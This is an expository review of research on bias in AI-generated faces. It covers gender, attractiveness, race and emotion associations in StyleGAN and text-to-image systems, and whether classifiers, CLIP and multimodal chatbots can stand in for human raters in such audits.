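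An auditor could measure the effect of entanglement by adding glasses to the same generated faces in two ways, with Photoshop and with a latent edit. Suppose that the Photoshopped glasses raise intelligence ratings by 1.2 points and the latent edit raises them by 1.6. If the glasses look alike and equally real, the extra 0.4 points come from entanglement. Edits can't show how often the generator puts glasses on men and women, so the auditor also has to count glasses in a random sample of generated faces.

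The figures for smiling allow a rough calculation of how the two kinds of evidence combine. Classifiers found smiles on 60% of StyleGAN2's women and 50% of its men. If people responded to these faces as they did to the happy and neutral photographs in the table, the average trust ratings would be

women: 0.6 × 4.76 + 0.4 × 4.12 = 4.50

men: 0.5 × 4.16 + 0.5 × 3.69 = 3.93

The women would lead by 0.58 points. If only 50% of them smiled, their average would be 4.44 and the lead would shrink to 0.52. The generator's association between women and smiling would contribute about 0.06 points, or a tenth of the gap. The rest could come from what raters believe about women or from other visible differences, such as the shape of the face. Editing smiles can't separate these two explanations.

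## Do text-to-image systems make the same associations?

In the StyleGAN experiments, people supplied the traits by rating finished faces or moving sliders to fit a word. A text-to-image system takes the word itself as input, so an auditor can request "a competent person" a few hundred times and count the women in the pictures. Because no rater judges competence, a lopsided count must come from the system rather than from raters' ideas about competent people. The system learned from captioned images what usually goes with the word.

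The other option is to prompt for a nurse or a lawyer without mentioning traits, and have people rate the faces. The raters' stereotypes then affect the result, as they did with StyleGAN. But this audit is closer to ordinary use, since few people specify attractiveness when they ask for a picture of a nurse.

A count from the prompt "competent person" gives the share of women among the "competent" people a system draws. That share also depends on how many women the system draws in general, so it isn't the same measure as D and means little without the count for plain "person".

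### Sixteen pairs of traits in 2022

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) tested this in *A Friendly Face* with DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as "powerless" and "powerful", from a psychological model of stereotypes and asked each system for 12 portraits per word. They also asked for 24 portraits of "a person", which brought the total to 408 images per system. They labelled gender, skin colour and age themselves.

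The three systems made different associations. Midjourney drew more men for words about power and status, and more women for their opposites. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion both drew more men for words such as "dishonest". DALL-E 2 showed no significant gender difference for any group of traits, but it drew mostly men throughout. Some results contradicted the stereotypes the researchers expected. For example, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion tended to give "threatening" people lighter skin. But all three systems tended to draw darker-skinned men for "poor".

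Twelve images per word are so few that if eight show men, the 95% interval for the true share of men runs from about 39% to 86%. Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also had to add the name of a colour film, Kodak Portra 400, to the Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts to get realistic photographs. People who mention that film in a caption may photograph a different mix of subjects than other photographers do, so the film's name could account for some of the difference between these two systems and DALL-E 2.

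### No competent women in 64 pictures

*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) used fewer words, with more pictures for each. In March and April 2025, the researchers asked three newer systems for a colour portrait photograph of a "person", a "warm person" and a "competent person", 64 times each. One researcher coded the gender of the person in every image by eye, and a second coded a fifth of the images and agreed every time. The table gives the share of women.

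| System | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |
| All three | 73% (141 of 192) | 71% (137 of 192) | 23% (45 of 192) |

The researchers tested each count against an even split. By that test, Midjourney's 42% women for "competent" isn't a significant bias. But Midjourney drew 84% women for "person", so adding "competent" halved their share. DALL·E 3 drew fewer women than Midjourney when the prompt included "competent", although the word changed its output much less. Stable Diffusion XL had the most extreme result, with no women in 64 images, which would be unlikely if its true share of women were much above 5%.

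The word "warm" made almost no difference, but this is only weak evidence that these systems don't link friendliness with women. Two of them already drew more than 80% women for "person", so there was little room for an increase. "Warm" can also refer to temperature. Fraser and colleagues had replaced "warm" and "cold" with "friendly" and "unfriendly" because a system might draw someone who was physically cold.

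Weinmann and colleagues made another 768 images with the prompts "man" and "woman" to study smiles and head tilt. These images show how the systems draw each sex, but not what they associate with "warm" or "competent". Every face from DALL·E 3 smiled, as did 97% of those from Stable Diffusion XL, but only two of Midjourney's 256 did. Calculated from the published counts, D for smiling is zero for DALL·E 3, about 0.05 for Stable Diffusion XL and less than 0.02 for Midjourney, compared with 0.10 for StyleGAN2.

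Even among the smiling faces, women smiled more broadly, with their lips curving by an average of 16.6 degrees, compared with 14.0 for men. Measurements from software that locates points on a face also showed that women tilted their heads by an average of 7.7 degrees and men by 5.6. The difference was largest in DALL·E 3 and not significant in Midjourney.

### Do "intelligent" faces resemble "attractive" ones?

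Two studies of lookism (preferential treatment based on appearance) tested whether Stable Diffusion reproduces the halo effect of beauty. They grew out of *My Kind of Woman* (2024), in which Doh and Karagianni generated 2,400 "attractive" and "unattractive" faces to test gender classifiers.

In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) generated 13,200 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used eleven prompts, one neutral and the others each containing "attractive", "intelligent", "trustworthy", "sociable", "happy" or the opposite of one of these words. For each prompt, they made 200 images of each of six groups, Asian, Black and White women and men.

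The researchers compared the faces using CLIP instead of human raters. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions, and it converts each image into 512 numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for each group of images and measured the distances between the averages. For Asian and Black women, faces made with positive words were close to the "attractive" ones, and faces made with negative words were close to the "unattractive" ones. The results for White women were inconsistent, and some positive words produced faces closer to the "unattractive" ones.

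In the second study, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, compared 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with as many from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They cropped each image to the face and compared individual images instead of averages:

L = mean distance to "unattractive" faces − mean distance to "attractive" faces

A positive L means that the faces for a word lie closer to the "attractive" ones. L was positive for the positive words and negative for their opposites in both models and in every group, although one result, for sociable Asian men, was not significant. This included White women drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, for whom the first study had found no consistent link. The generator and prompts were the same in both studies, so the difference probably came from the cropping or the new measure.

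CLIP also has its own associations. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) varied the age, gender, race, expression, lighting and pose of synthetic faces separately and found that CLIP's social judgements depended on age, gender and race. CLIP's most extreme values were for Black women, one of the groups with the strongest lookism in the first study, so CLIP could have contributed to that result. The second study also used ArcFace, a face-recognition model, and found the same general pattern, so CLIP's associations are unlikely to explain all of it.

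Doh and colleagues also conclude that Stable Diffusion 3.5 beautifies women by default. With the neutral prompt, its women were closer to "attractive" faces in CLIP's embedding space, while its men were closer to "unattractive" ones. But L can be positive just because the "unattractive" faces are more varied. For example, if faces had only two coordinates, the neutral faces could all be at (0, 0) and the attractive ones at (10, 0), with the unattractive ones split evenly between (−10, 8) and (−10, −8). The neutral faces would be exactly midway between the averages of the other two groups, but their mean distance would be 10 to the attractive faces and 12.8 to the unattractive ones, so L would be 2.8.

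Comparing "intelligent" with "unintelligent" largely avoids this problem, because the extra variety raises L for both. The evidence is therefore stronger for the link between attractiveness and the positive words than for the claim about neutral prompts.

The distances don't show what the faces have in common, though. Age is one candidate, since software estimated that positive words generally produced younger people. A more direct test would be to show people the "intelligent" and "unintelligent" faces without the prompts and ask how attractive each one is.

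### Angry people are middle-aged

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested emotions instead of traits. It prompted eight text-to-image models for a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or a person with no emotion specified, and collected 1,000 faces from each model for each prompt. Software estimated gender, race, age and attractiveness. Human raters checked only the racial categories. The 19 raters could tell White, Black and Asian faces apart but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones.

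On average, 58% of the faces from the neutral prompt were men. The share rose to 74% for "sad" and 73% for "fearful", although people more often associate sadness and fear with women. All four negative emotions produced more men, more White people and older faces than the neutral prompt did. These models therefore don't simply reproduce the human stereotype of each emotion.

Misclassified women can't account for the extra men. In the second lookism study, FairFace, the classifier used here, mistook up to 11% of the women from negative prompts for men. An 11% error rate would lower a 42% share of women by less than 5 points, but the share for "sad" fell by 16 points. In the emotion study's own tests, FairFace correctly recognized at least 97% of each gender for every emotion.

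The share of faces that software put in its lowest attractiveness class rose from 3.4% for the neutral prompt to 46% for "disgusted". A disgusted expression distorts the face, so a rise is unsurprising. But emotion words also change who appears in the picture, as the figures for anger show. People aged 40 to 59 made up 7.5% of the neutral faces and 53.8% of the angry ones. Among neutral faces, software put 18.1% of the middle-aged people in the lowest class, but only 2.4% of the young ones. The change in age alone would therefore add about

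0.463 × (18.1 − 2.4) = 7.3 points

to the lowest class. The total increase for anger was 13.9 points, so roughly half of it comes from drawing older people. The software also made more mistakes with middle-aged faces than with young ones, so this is only a rough estimate.

The prompt's language can matter as much as an emotion word. The Chinese model Kolors drew women 46% of the time when asked for a person in English, but 0.3% of the time when asked in Chinese with equally gender-neutral wording. Three other Chinese models showed no such drop.

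### Twenty-three systems against photographs

Unlike these studies, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) had people rate generated faces on a trait. The trait was attractiveness, which the prompts never mentioned. The researchers asked 27 systems, released from 2022 to 2026, for women and men in eight occupations, using 14 racial, ethnic and national labels. They generated five images per system for each combination of these terms and for each combination with one term left out, which produced 51,300 faces.

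Software scored all of them, and 550 American adults rated 1,374 images (760 generated faces and 614 photographs of real people) on a seven-point scale. Each image received about 20 ratings. The researchers cropped the rated images to an oval that excluded hair, clothes and background, so these can't explain the results.

The photographs averaged 3.10 points. All 23 systems with at least ten rated images scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points, and every difference remained significant after correction for the number of systems tested. The table shows seven of these systems.

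| System | Rated images | Points above photographs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 37 | 2.06 | 1.84 to 2.29 |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 29 | 1.81 | 1.52 to 2.10 |
| Midjourney v8 | 59 | 1.62 | 1.37 to 1.87 |
| Midjourney v6 | 33 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 26 | 0.85 | 0.50 to 1.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 49 | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.63 |

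These gaps are large. Even the smallest is about the size of the 0.3-point difference in the smiling example. Raters preferred the generated faces among both women and men, and in each of six broad racial and ethnic groups. Sexual attraction doesn't explain the preference, because men attracted to women rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men, and women attracted to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women.

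The size of the gap depends on which photographs represent real people. Alvero and colleagues combined six research collections. On one software measure, the generated faces scored almost two standard deviations higher than the faces in the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardized portraits. They scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in MEBeauty, a collection made for research on facial beauty. Image quality may also affect the gap, because some of the photographs are everyday pictures taken in poor light.

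Alvero and colleagues also used two software measures to compare the generated faces with profile pictures of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23% of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model. Among faces from prompts for women, 37% did.

### The gap between White and Black faces

Alvero and colleagues compared racial groups using attractiveness scores from software. Two of their measures, SCUT and MEBeauty, are neural networks trained on people's attractiveness ratings. The third, CelebA, estimates how likely a face is to be labeled "attractive," based on a set of labeled celebrity photographs. On average, faces from prompts for White people scored highest, and those from prompts for Nigerian people scored lowest. On SCUT and MEBeauty, White faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 systems.

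Each measure has its own scale, so the sizes of the gaps are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | White–Black gap, photographs | White–Black gap, generated | Left after adjustment | White–Nigerian gap, generated | Left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 77% | 0.77 | 77% |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 99% | 1.00 | 88% |
| CelebA | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0% | 0.18 | −3% |

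The photographs help to test whether the software simply scores White faces higher. If it added the same amount to every White face's score, the gap between White and Black faces would be equally large in photographs and generated images, but it is about two to six times as large in the generated images. Scores rose more from photographs to generated images for White faces than for Black faces, by 0.73 standard deviations on SCUT, 0.69 on MEBeauty and about 0.45 on CelebA.

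This check removes a constant bonus, but it can't rule out that the software responds differently to the same improvement. Suppose that clearer skin raises a White face's score by 1 point and a Black face's by 0.5. A generator that gave everyone clearer skin would then widen the gap by half a point without treating the groups differently. This is a particular concern for SCUT, which was trained only on Asian and White faces.

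The researchers used regressions to adjust for perceived age, skin lightness, fullness of the face, blur, and 38 other features such as makeup, hair and smiling. Most of the gap remained on SCUT and MEBeauty. It disappeared on CelebA, but there the same model produces both the attractiveness score and the 38 features, so controlling for the features may have also removed the differences in attractiveness that the score measures.

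Alvero and colleagues think the remaining gaps are more consistent with systems linking beauty to the racial label than to a few isolated features. That is possible, but the gaps could also come from details of face shape or skin texture that the software didn't measure. The human ratings don't settle the question either. People preferred generated faces to photographs within every group, but that could happen whether the gap between groups was growing or shrinking.

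### Which StyleGAN findings recur?

Miller and colleagues found that people rated StyleGAN2's white faces as more attractive than real ones, and Alvero's raters did the same for faces from every newer system that had enough images.

Faces from the newer systems may also score higher than StyleGAN2's. Alvero and colleagues used their software to score 211 StyleGAN2 faces and about 46,000 FFHQ photographs. StyleGAN2's faces scored 0.45 standard deviations above FFHQ on SCUT and 0.39 on MEBeauty, while the newer systems averaged 1.25 and 0.87 above it. On CelebA, however, the newer faces scored below StyleGAN2's. StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, so its differences from FFHQ show a change from training photographs to generated faces. Truncation could have increased that change. For the newer systems, FFHQ is only a comparison set.

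The gender gap in smiling also appears in text-to-image systems, but as a difference in how broadly the people in the images smile. Many newer systems generate mostly White faces, but Hunyuan, one of the Chinese models in the emotion study, generated about 90% Asian faces when given a neutral prompt.

The evidence is less clear on whether women still look younger than men. Six of the eight models in the emotion study drew people aged 20 to 39 more than 80% of the time, which leaves little room for an age gap. In Fraser's 2022 images, though, the words that led Midjourney to draw women also tended to make the people look younger.

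Faces made to look "intelligent" in the StyleGAN slider experiment leaned male, as "competent" ones did in Weinmann's. With StyleGAN2's mix of faces, a preference for glasses could reduce the share of women to no lower than 25%. Stable Diffusion XL generated no women, so if its faces had a similar mix, glasses alone couldn't explain the result. Weinmann and colleagues didn't count glasses or suits. Doing so would show whether the system's images of competent people include the same glasses and suits that slider participants gave to intelligent ones.

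Researchers have also used ratings of StyleGAN2 faces to study newer models. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Wolfe and colleagues compared the judgements of 43 versions of CLIP with the human ratings in *One Million Impressions*. The models had learned people's associations even for invisible traits, such as trustworthiness, and they matched the human ratings best on the traits raters agreed on most. Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to interpret prompts, inherited these associations. People's impressions of StyleGAN2 faces can therefore help predict what a newer system will draw, at least for traits on which people agree.

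However, neutral prompts don't provide a common baseline for comparison, and a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. In Weinmann's study, Stable Diffusion XL generated women 88% of the time when prompted for a "person". In the emotion study, which used slightly different wording, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so only 17% of the time.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

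Amplification is the hardest StyleGAN finding to look for in these systems, because most developers don't release their training images. The LAION collections used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion are one exception. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* cites researchers who could predict a substantial part of the bias in diffusion models from which words and groups appear together in such data.

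Even with the data, an auditor would have to separate its effect from that of preference tuning, or fine-tuning with reward models. Mannering and colleagues show how strong the effect of preference tuning can be. They edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results with five reward models. In four of the five, attractiveness had the strongest link with the score. They then asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score from one of these models. The adjustment overrode the prompt, raising the faces' attractiveness, as judged by software, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

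Preference tuning is therefore a plausible cause of the high ratings in Alvero's study, but the study can't confirm it. The gap between generated faces and photographs grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points between Midjourney v6 and v8, but fell slightly between OpenAI's two versions. Alvero and colleagues point out that a new release can change the training data, filters, tuning and architecture together, so these differences can't be attributed to tuning alone.

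A service may also change the prompt or its results before the user sees them. OpenAI, for example, modified DALL-E 2 to give more varied people when a prompt didn't specify who should appear. Suppose that a model draws 20% women for "competent person", and the service secretly adds "woman" to 30% of the prompts. The user then sees

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%

women, and can't distinguish this service from one whose model draws 44% women without help.

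Weinmann and colleagues suggest that corrections of this kind might explain why two systems drew so many women for "person", but the evidence is thin. Fraser and colleagues had already found mostly women in the neutral portraits from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in 2022. In Weinmann's data, the most balanced system was DALL·E 3, from the only company the researchers name as having announced such corrections.

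Auditors can run models with downloadable weights without using the company's service, which avoids the problem of hidden prompts. They could also test preference tuning directly by generating faces before and after tuning, with the same prompts and random noise, and having people rate both sets. Mannering and colleagues applied preference tuning to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that attractiveness rose, but they measured it with software.

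## Can a model take the place of human raters?

Many audits of text-to-image systems use software to count women or score attractiveness, mainly because human raters are expensive. Alvero and colleagues paid each rater $3.50 to judge 51 or 52 images. Collecting as many ratings per face for all 51,300 generated faces would have cost roughly $72,000 and taken more than 20,000 sessions. Their software scored every generated face it could detect, along with almost 90,000 photographs. It also gives the same image the same score every time, so another auditor can repeat the measurement.

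An automated rater, a model that answers attribute or trait questions in place of people, may share the bias it is supposed to measure. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which most of the smiling people were women may label some smiling men as women. An auditor who relies on those labels will then find a link between women and smiling even in a set of faces that has none.

The auditor can check directly for such errors in the model's answers to attribute questions. A few careful people can agree on whether a picture shows glasses, and the auditor can compare the model's answers with theirs. There is no correct trustworthiness score for a face, so the auditor can compare the model's score only with human opinion.

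### Labels that people can check

The better classifiers do well on clear cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asked two generators for groups such as "three Black women" and ran three classifiers on the 1,832 resulting faces. FairFace and CLIP matched the prompt's race for 95–96% of the faces and its gender for more than 99%. DeepFace's rates were 88% and 93%. Prompts that name a race and gender probably produce more typical-looking faces than neutral prompts do, so accuracy in an ordinary audit may be lower.

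Age is harder for a model to judge than race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that on labelled photographs, FairFace got 90% of races right, but only 73% of age groups on average across three collections. Most of its age errors put people in a neighbouring group.

A high overall accuracy can also hide errors that fall mainly on one kind of face. Doh and colleagues ran gender classifiers on images of women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace classified 68.7% of the "happy" women as women, but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. For InsightFace, the figures were 84.8% and 28.5%. DeepFace labelled at least 98.5% of the men correctly. FairFace misclassified few of the "unhappy" women as men, so most of DeepFace's errors must come from the classifier itself rather than from the generator making unhappy women look more masculine.

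Errors like these can create a false association between gender and smiling. Suppose a set contains 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group smiles, so D is zero. If DeepFace treated smiling and unsmiling women as it treated happy and unhappy ones, it would label 34 smiling women and 6 unsmiling women as women, and everyone else as men. Then 85% of the people labelled as women would be smiling, compared with 41% of those labelled as men (66 of 160), and the auditor would report a D of 0.44. Neutral faces probably cause fewer errors than unhappy ones, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the real gaps in smiling that auditors have found.

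*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace on 8,100 generated images of people at work and counted 76.4% as men. One of the researchers labelled 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. With so few images, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Even if DeepFace had mistaken women for men in 13% of all images, men would still make up 63%, so the check supports the main finding that most of the people shown were men, but not small differences between occupations. Measuring an error rate of around 4% to within 2 points takes about 370 hand-labelled images, and an auditor who suspects different error rates for smiling and unsmiling women needs that many images of each group.

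### Software and people disagree about Midjourney

The three attractiveness measures that Alvero and colleagues used correlated with average human ratings at 0.48 (SCUT), 0.51 (CelebA) and 0.61 (MEBeauty). Noise in the human ratings explains little of why these correlations fall short of 1. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.35, the average of 20 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.92, and correcting for the remaining noise raises the lowest correlation only to 0.50 and the highest only to 0.63.

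The researchers had decided in advance that SCUT, their primary measure, should reach at least 0.50. It fell just short, so they based their claims about the faces' attractiveness on the human ratings alone. SCUT had reached 0.92 on photographs held out from its own training collection, so a good result on pictures like those a measure was trained on is little evidence of how well it will work on generated ones.

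The disagreement was clearest for successive versions of Midjourney. The table shows how much higher its faces scored than photographs of real people. The automated gap is averaged over the three measures.

| Version | Automated gap (standard deviations) | Human-rated gap (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |

The software scores and human ratings use different units, but they moved in opposite directions. An auditor with only the software would conclude that Midjourney's faces were becoming more ordinary, while people found them increasingly attractive. Some of the disagreement could come from the images, since people rated only small samples of cropped faces and the software scored far more. The two methods also disagreed on two of Google's systems and one of xAI's, where the software found no gap or a negative one but people still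 preferred the generated faces to the photographs. Alvero and colleagues suggest that software trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer generated faces appealing, though they didn't test this.

The choice of software can reverse a gender gap. SCUT scored generated men 0.15 standard deviations above generated women, whereas MEBeauty scored the women 0.92 standard deviations above the men.

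### A chatbot is worth two or three raters

General-purpose chatbots that accept images may match human taste more closely. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with 2,513 people who had rated the attractiveness of 102 standardized photographs. The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice. The rankings from GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated with the average human ranking at 0.74 to 0.76. Grok 4.20 reached 0.58, close to a typical person's 0.59.

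Three of the models therefore ranked the faces more like the average person than most individuals do. But audits rely on panels of raters. Two people's rankings correlated at 0.35 in this study. A panel's expected correlation with the average of everyone is the square root of its Spearman-Brown reliability, which gives 0.59 for one person, 0.72 for two, 0.79 for three and 0.96 for twenty. A model with a correlation of 0.75 therefore matches the average more closely than a panel of two people would, but less closely than a panel of three.

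Running the model more times doesn't change this. The chatbots' answers vary between runs, so Grandas and colleagues had already averaged 6 runs for Claude and GPT, 9 for Gemini and 41 for Grok. Averaging makes a model's answers more stable, as it would for one person asked 41 times, but it doesn't add other people's opinions.

The models also scored the faces too high, averaging 4.41 to 5.21 points out of 7, compared with 3.02 for people. The excess varied between groups, so it doesn't cancel out when groups are compared. After adjustment for age and ethnicity, people rated women 0.65 points above men, but the models rated them only 0.12 to 0.22 points higher. The models' narrower use of the scale can't fully explain this smaller gap, because three of the four models' ratings fell with age about as steeply as people's did.

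Relative to white faces, all four models also rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points more favourably than people did. These figures come from a small set of photographs, with only 13 Black faces. An auditor who used these models to predict people's reactions would miss at least two-thirds of the gender gap, though more equal scores may be welcome for other uses.

### Four models search for an intelligent face

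Cherep and colleagues replaced people with multimodal language models in a slider-based search. In the original procedure, people dragged a slider to the best position. The models tended to swing back and forth or make tiny moves, and every move required a new image, so the researchers had them choose between two faces instead.

Ten sliders, each running from 0 to 1, control FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image system. At every step, the computer moves the next slider to a random position and generates the resulting face. The model compares this proposed face with the current one and picks the better match for a word such as "trustworthy". If it picks the proposed face, that face becomes the current one. Otherwise the current face stays. The method uses the same choice rule as Sanborn and Griffiths's two-picture procedure, but changes only one slider at a time.

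A model with no preference would accept half of all proposals and leave the slider's positions spread evenly around a median of 0.5. A median above 0.5 means the model favours more of the feature. But if a model always picks the slightly better face, the chain moves to an extreme and stays there, so a weak but consistent preference can look like a strong one.

For each of eight words, each model ran ten chains of 2,000 steps, far more than Harrison and colleagues' participants did. The table gives some of the median slider positions.

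| Word: slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent: glasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hardworking: glasses | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fun: smiling | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trustworthy: smiling | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Trustworthy: feminine | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy: glasses | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
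| Attractive: East Asian | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Criminal: masculine or receding hairline | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

On average across the models, glasses ranked first for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and smiling ranked first for "fun" and "trustworthy". For "trustworthy", smiling scored only about 0.01 higher than the feminine slider, and the models differed on whether glasses helped. Across all face sliders and words, the rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.30 to 0.56.

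The demographic results were more consistent. For "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", all four models kept the East Asian and masculine sliders below 0.5. For "youthful", three moved the East Asian slider above 0.5. All four kept the feminine slider low for "criminal".

Software named the sliders, and the names can be misleading. The other candidate labels for the masculine slider included stubble and crow's feet, so a model might keep that slider low because it preferred younger faces. For "intelligent", the models kept both the masculine and the feminine slider below 0.5, which would make little sense if the two were opposites. One candidate label for the smiling slider was East Asian ethnicity, so even that slider may change more than the expression.

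Some of the disagreement between models may come from unfinished searches. Chains for the same word should settle on similar faces wherever they start. The R-hat statistic compares variation between chains with variation within them, and it is close to 1 when they have settled. It exceeded 1.5 for 32% of Gemini's face results and 22% of Qwen's, but for no more than 1% of Claude's and GPT's. The most extreme numbers in the table, which are often Gemini's, are therefore among the least certain.

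Cherep and colleagues also had the models score faces from 1 to 10 while only one slider changed. This method found weaker preferences than the search did. The two methods differed most for words where the sliders interacted, such as when glasses suit a word only in combination with another feature. The search can detect such combinations, but its stronger preferences aren't necessarily more accurate, since all-or-nothing choices would also produce them.

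In a separate test, the sliders never produced a recognizable elderly person, so the searches can't show whether the models associate old age with trustworthiness or intelligence.

The study compared the models with one another, not with people using the same sliders. The models' results for "intelligent" and "fun" match those of people who steered StyleGAN. But those people's "attractive" faces tended to smile, while three of the four models kept the smiling slider below 0.5 for that word. Having people use the FLUX sliders would show whether the models or the generator caused the difference.

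### How CLIP responds to a smile

Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP on 18,000 of Liang and colleagues' edited faces, with 30 images of each version of a face. They used CLIP's measure of how well an image fits a caption to compute

score = fit with "a photo of a friendly person" − fit with "a photo of a person"

and did the same for many other words. The subtraction matters because the plain caption itself fitted Asian women best and Black men worst.

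As faces went from a frown to a smile, CLIP's scores rose for positive words and fell for negative ones, as human ratings generally do. Smiling affected the scores more than age did, and lighting about as much as age. But lighting moved the scores for positive and negative words in the same direction, so a higher "friendly" score caused by lighting doesn't mean that the face looked friendlier. If training photographs are unevenly lit and generated faces are not, an auditor who scores only "friendly" could mistake the difference in lighting for a difference in friendliness. Subtracting the score for "unfriendly" should remove much of this error.

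The effect of smiling also differed between groups. Black women had the lowest competence scores of the six groups when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. A generator that made everyone smile more would therefore seem to raise Black women's perceived competence the most. Nobody rated the same faces on these traits, so it is unclear whether people would react this way.

The patterns for Black women were hard to see in two collections of ordinary photographs, where expression and lighting weren't controlled. A check on ordinary photographs could therefore miss a bias in the automated rater that shows up with edited faces. The study tested only one version of CLIP.

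### Are language models more biased than people?

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, asked language models to choose the more competent or trustworthy of two computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had altered the faces along scales built from human ratings, so one face in each pair was the expected choice. The faces in a pair were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on these scales. The table shows how often each model chose the expected face for competence.

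| Rater | 2 apart | 6 apart | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (estimated) | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 100% | 96% |

Lehr and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models amplify human bias. They also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on a nine-point scale. A face's position on the competence scale explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 3.6% in people's. They caution that neither comparison exactly replicates a human study. The figures for people are estimates from ratings in earlier research, since no people made the same choices between pairs.

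Much of the difference may come from comparing one model's repeated answers with those of many different people. If every person had a 63% chance of choosing the expected face in every pair, the majority of a panel of 25 would choose it about 90% of the time. The models' choices may therefore resemble the average opinion of a panel more than that of an unusually biased person. This could help an auditor who needs only the average, but when a model picks one face 95% of the time, its answers don't show that more than a third of people would pick the other.

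GPT-4o also differed from the human average on extreme faces. People often rated the faces at the top of the competence scale as less competent than more moderate ones, while GPT-4o rated them highest of all. It seems to have extended the general trend too far. The newer models sometimes did slightly worse on the most distant pairs, as people might.

For trustworthiness, GPT-4o chose the expected face in 73% of all pairs, but in only 53% of pairs whose faces were 2 standard deviations apart, which is no better than chance. The gaps in most audits are smaller than 2 standard deviations. The researchers didn't test the newer models on trustworthiness.

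A model's agreement with people can also look better than it is. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) had GPT-4o and human raters judge the personalities of characters in generated story illustrations. Their scores correlated at 0.61, and they agreed on whether a trait was above or below neutral in 87% of cases, rising to 98% for openness. The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 50%. But if both had rated 95% of the characters as open, they would have agreed about 90% of the time even if their ratings were unrelated. The paper advises against replacing human raters with the model.

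### Which tasks still need people?

Software can label gender, glasses and other clear attributes across the whole set if people check enough images from every group and pipeline stage. It is less suited to labeling faint expressions. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a benchmark of 40 facial emotions on which even the human experts agreed little. It finds that models' measured agreement with the experts depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and read the answer, whereas an earlier evaluation had concluded that the models did no better than guessing. An auditor should therefore settle on the prompt and answer format before looking at any gaps between groups.

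For trait questions, automated scores can reduce the number of human ratings but not replace them. The auditor scores every face with software, has people rate a random sample, and computes

corrected average = automated average for all faces + average of (human − automated) in the sample

For example, if software gives 10,000 generated women an average of 4.6 points, and people rate a random 300 of them 0.5 points lower on average than the software does, the corrected average is 4.1. The auditor has to make this correction separately for women and men and for every stage or version, because the error can differ between them, as it did for Midjourney.

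If the auditor first rescales the model's scores to fit the human ratings as closely as possible, the number of faces people must rate falls by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between the scores and the ratings. That is a reduction of about 23% at SCUT's correlation of 0.48, and about 56% at a correlation of 0.75.

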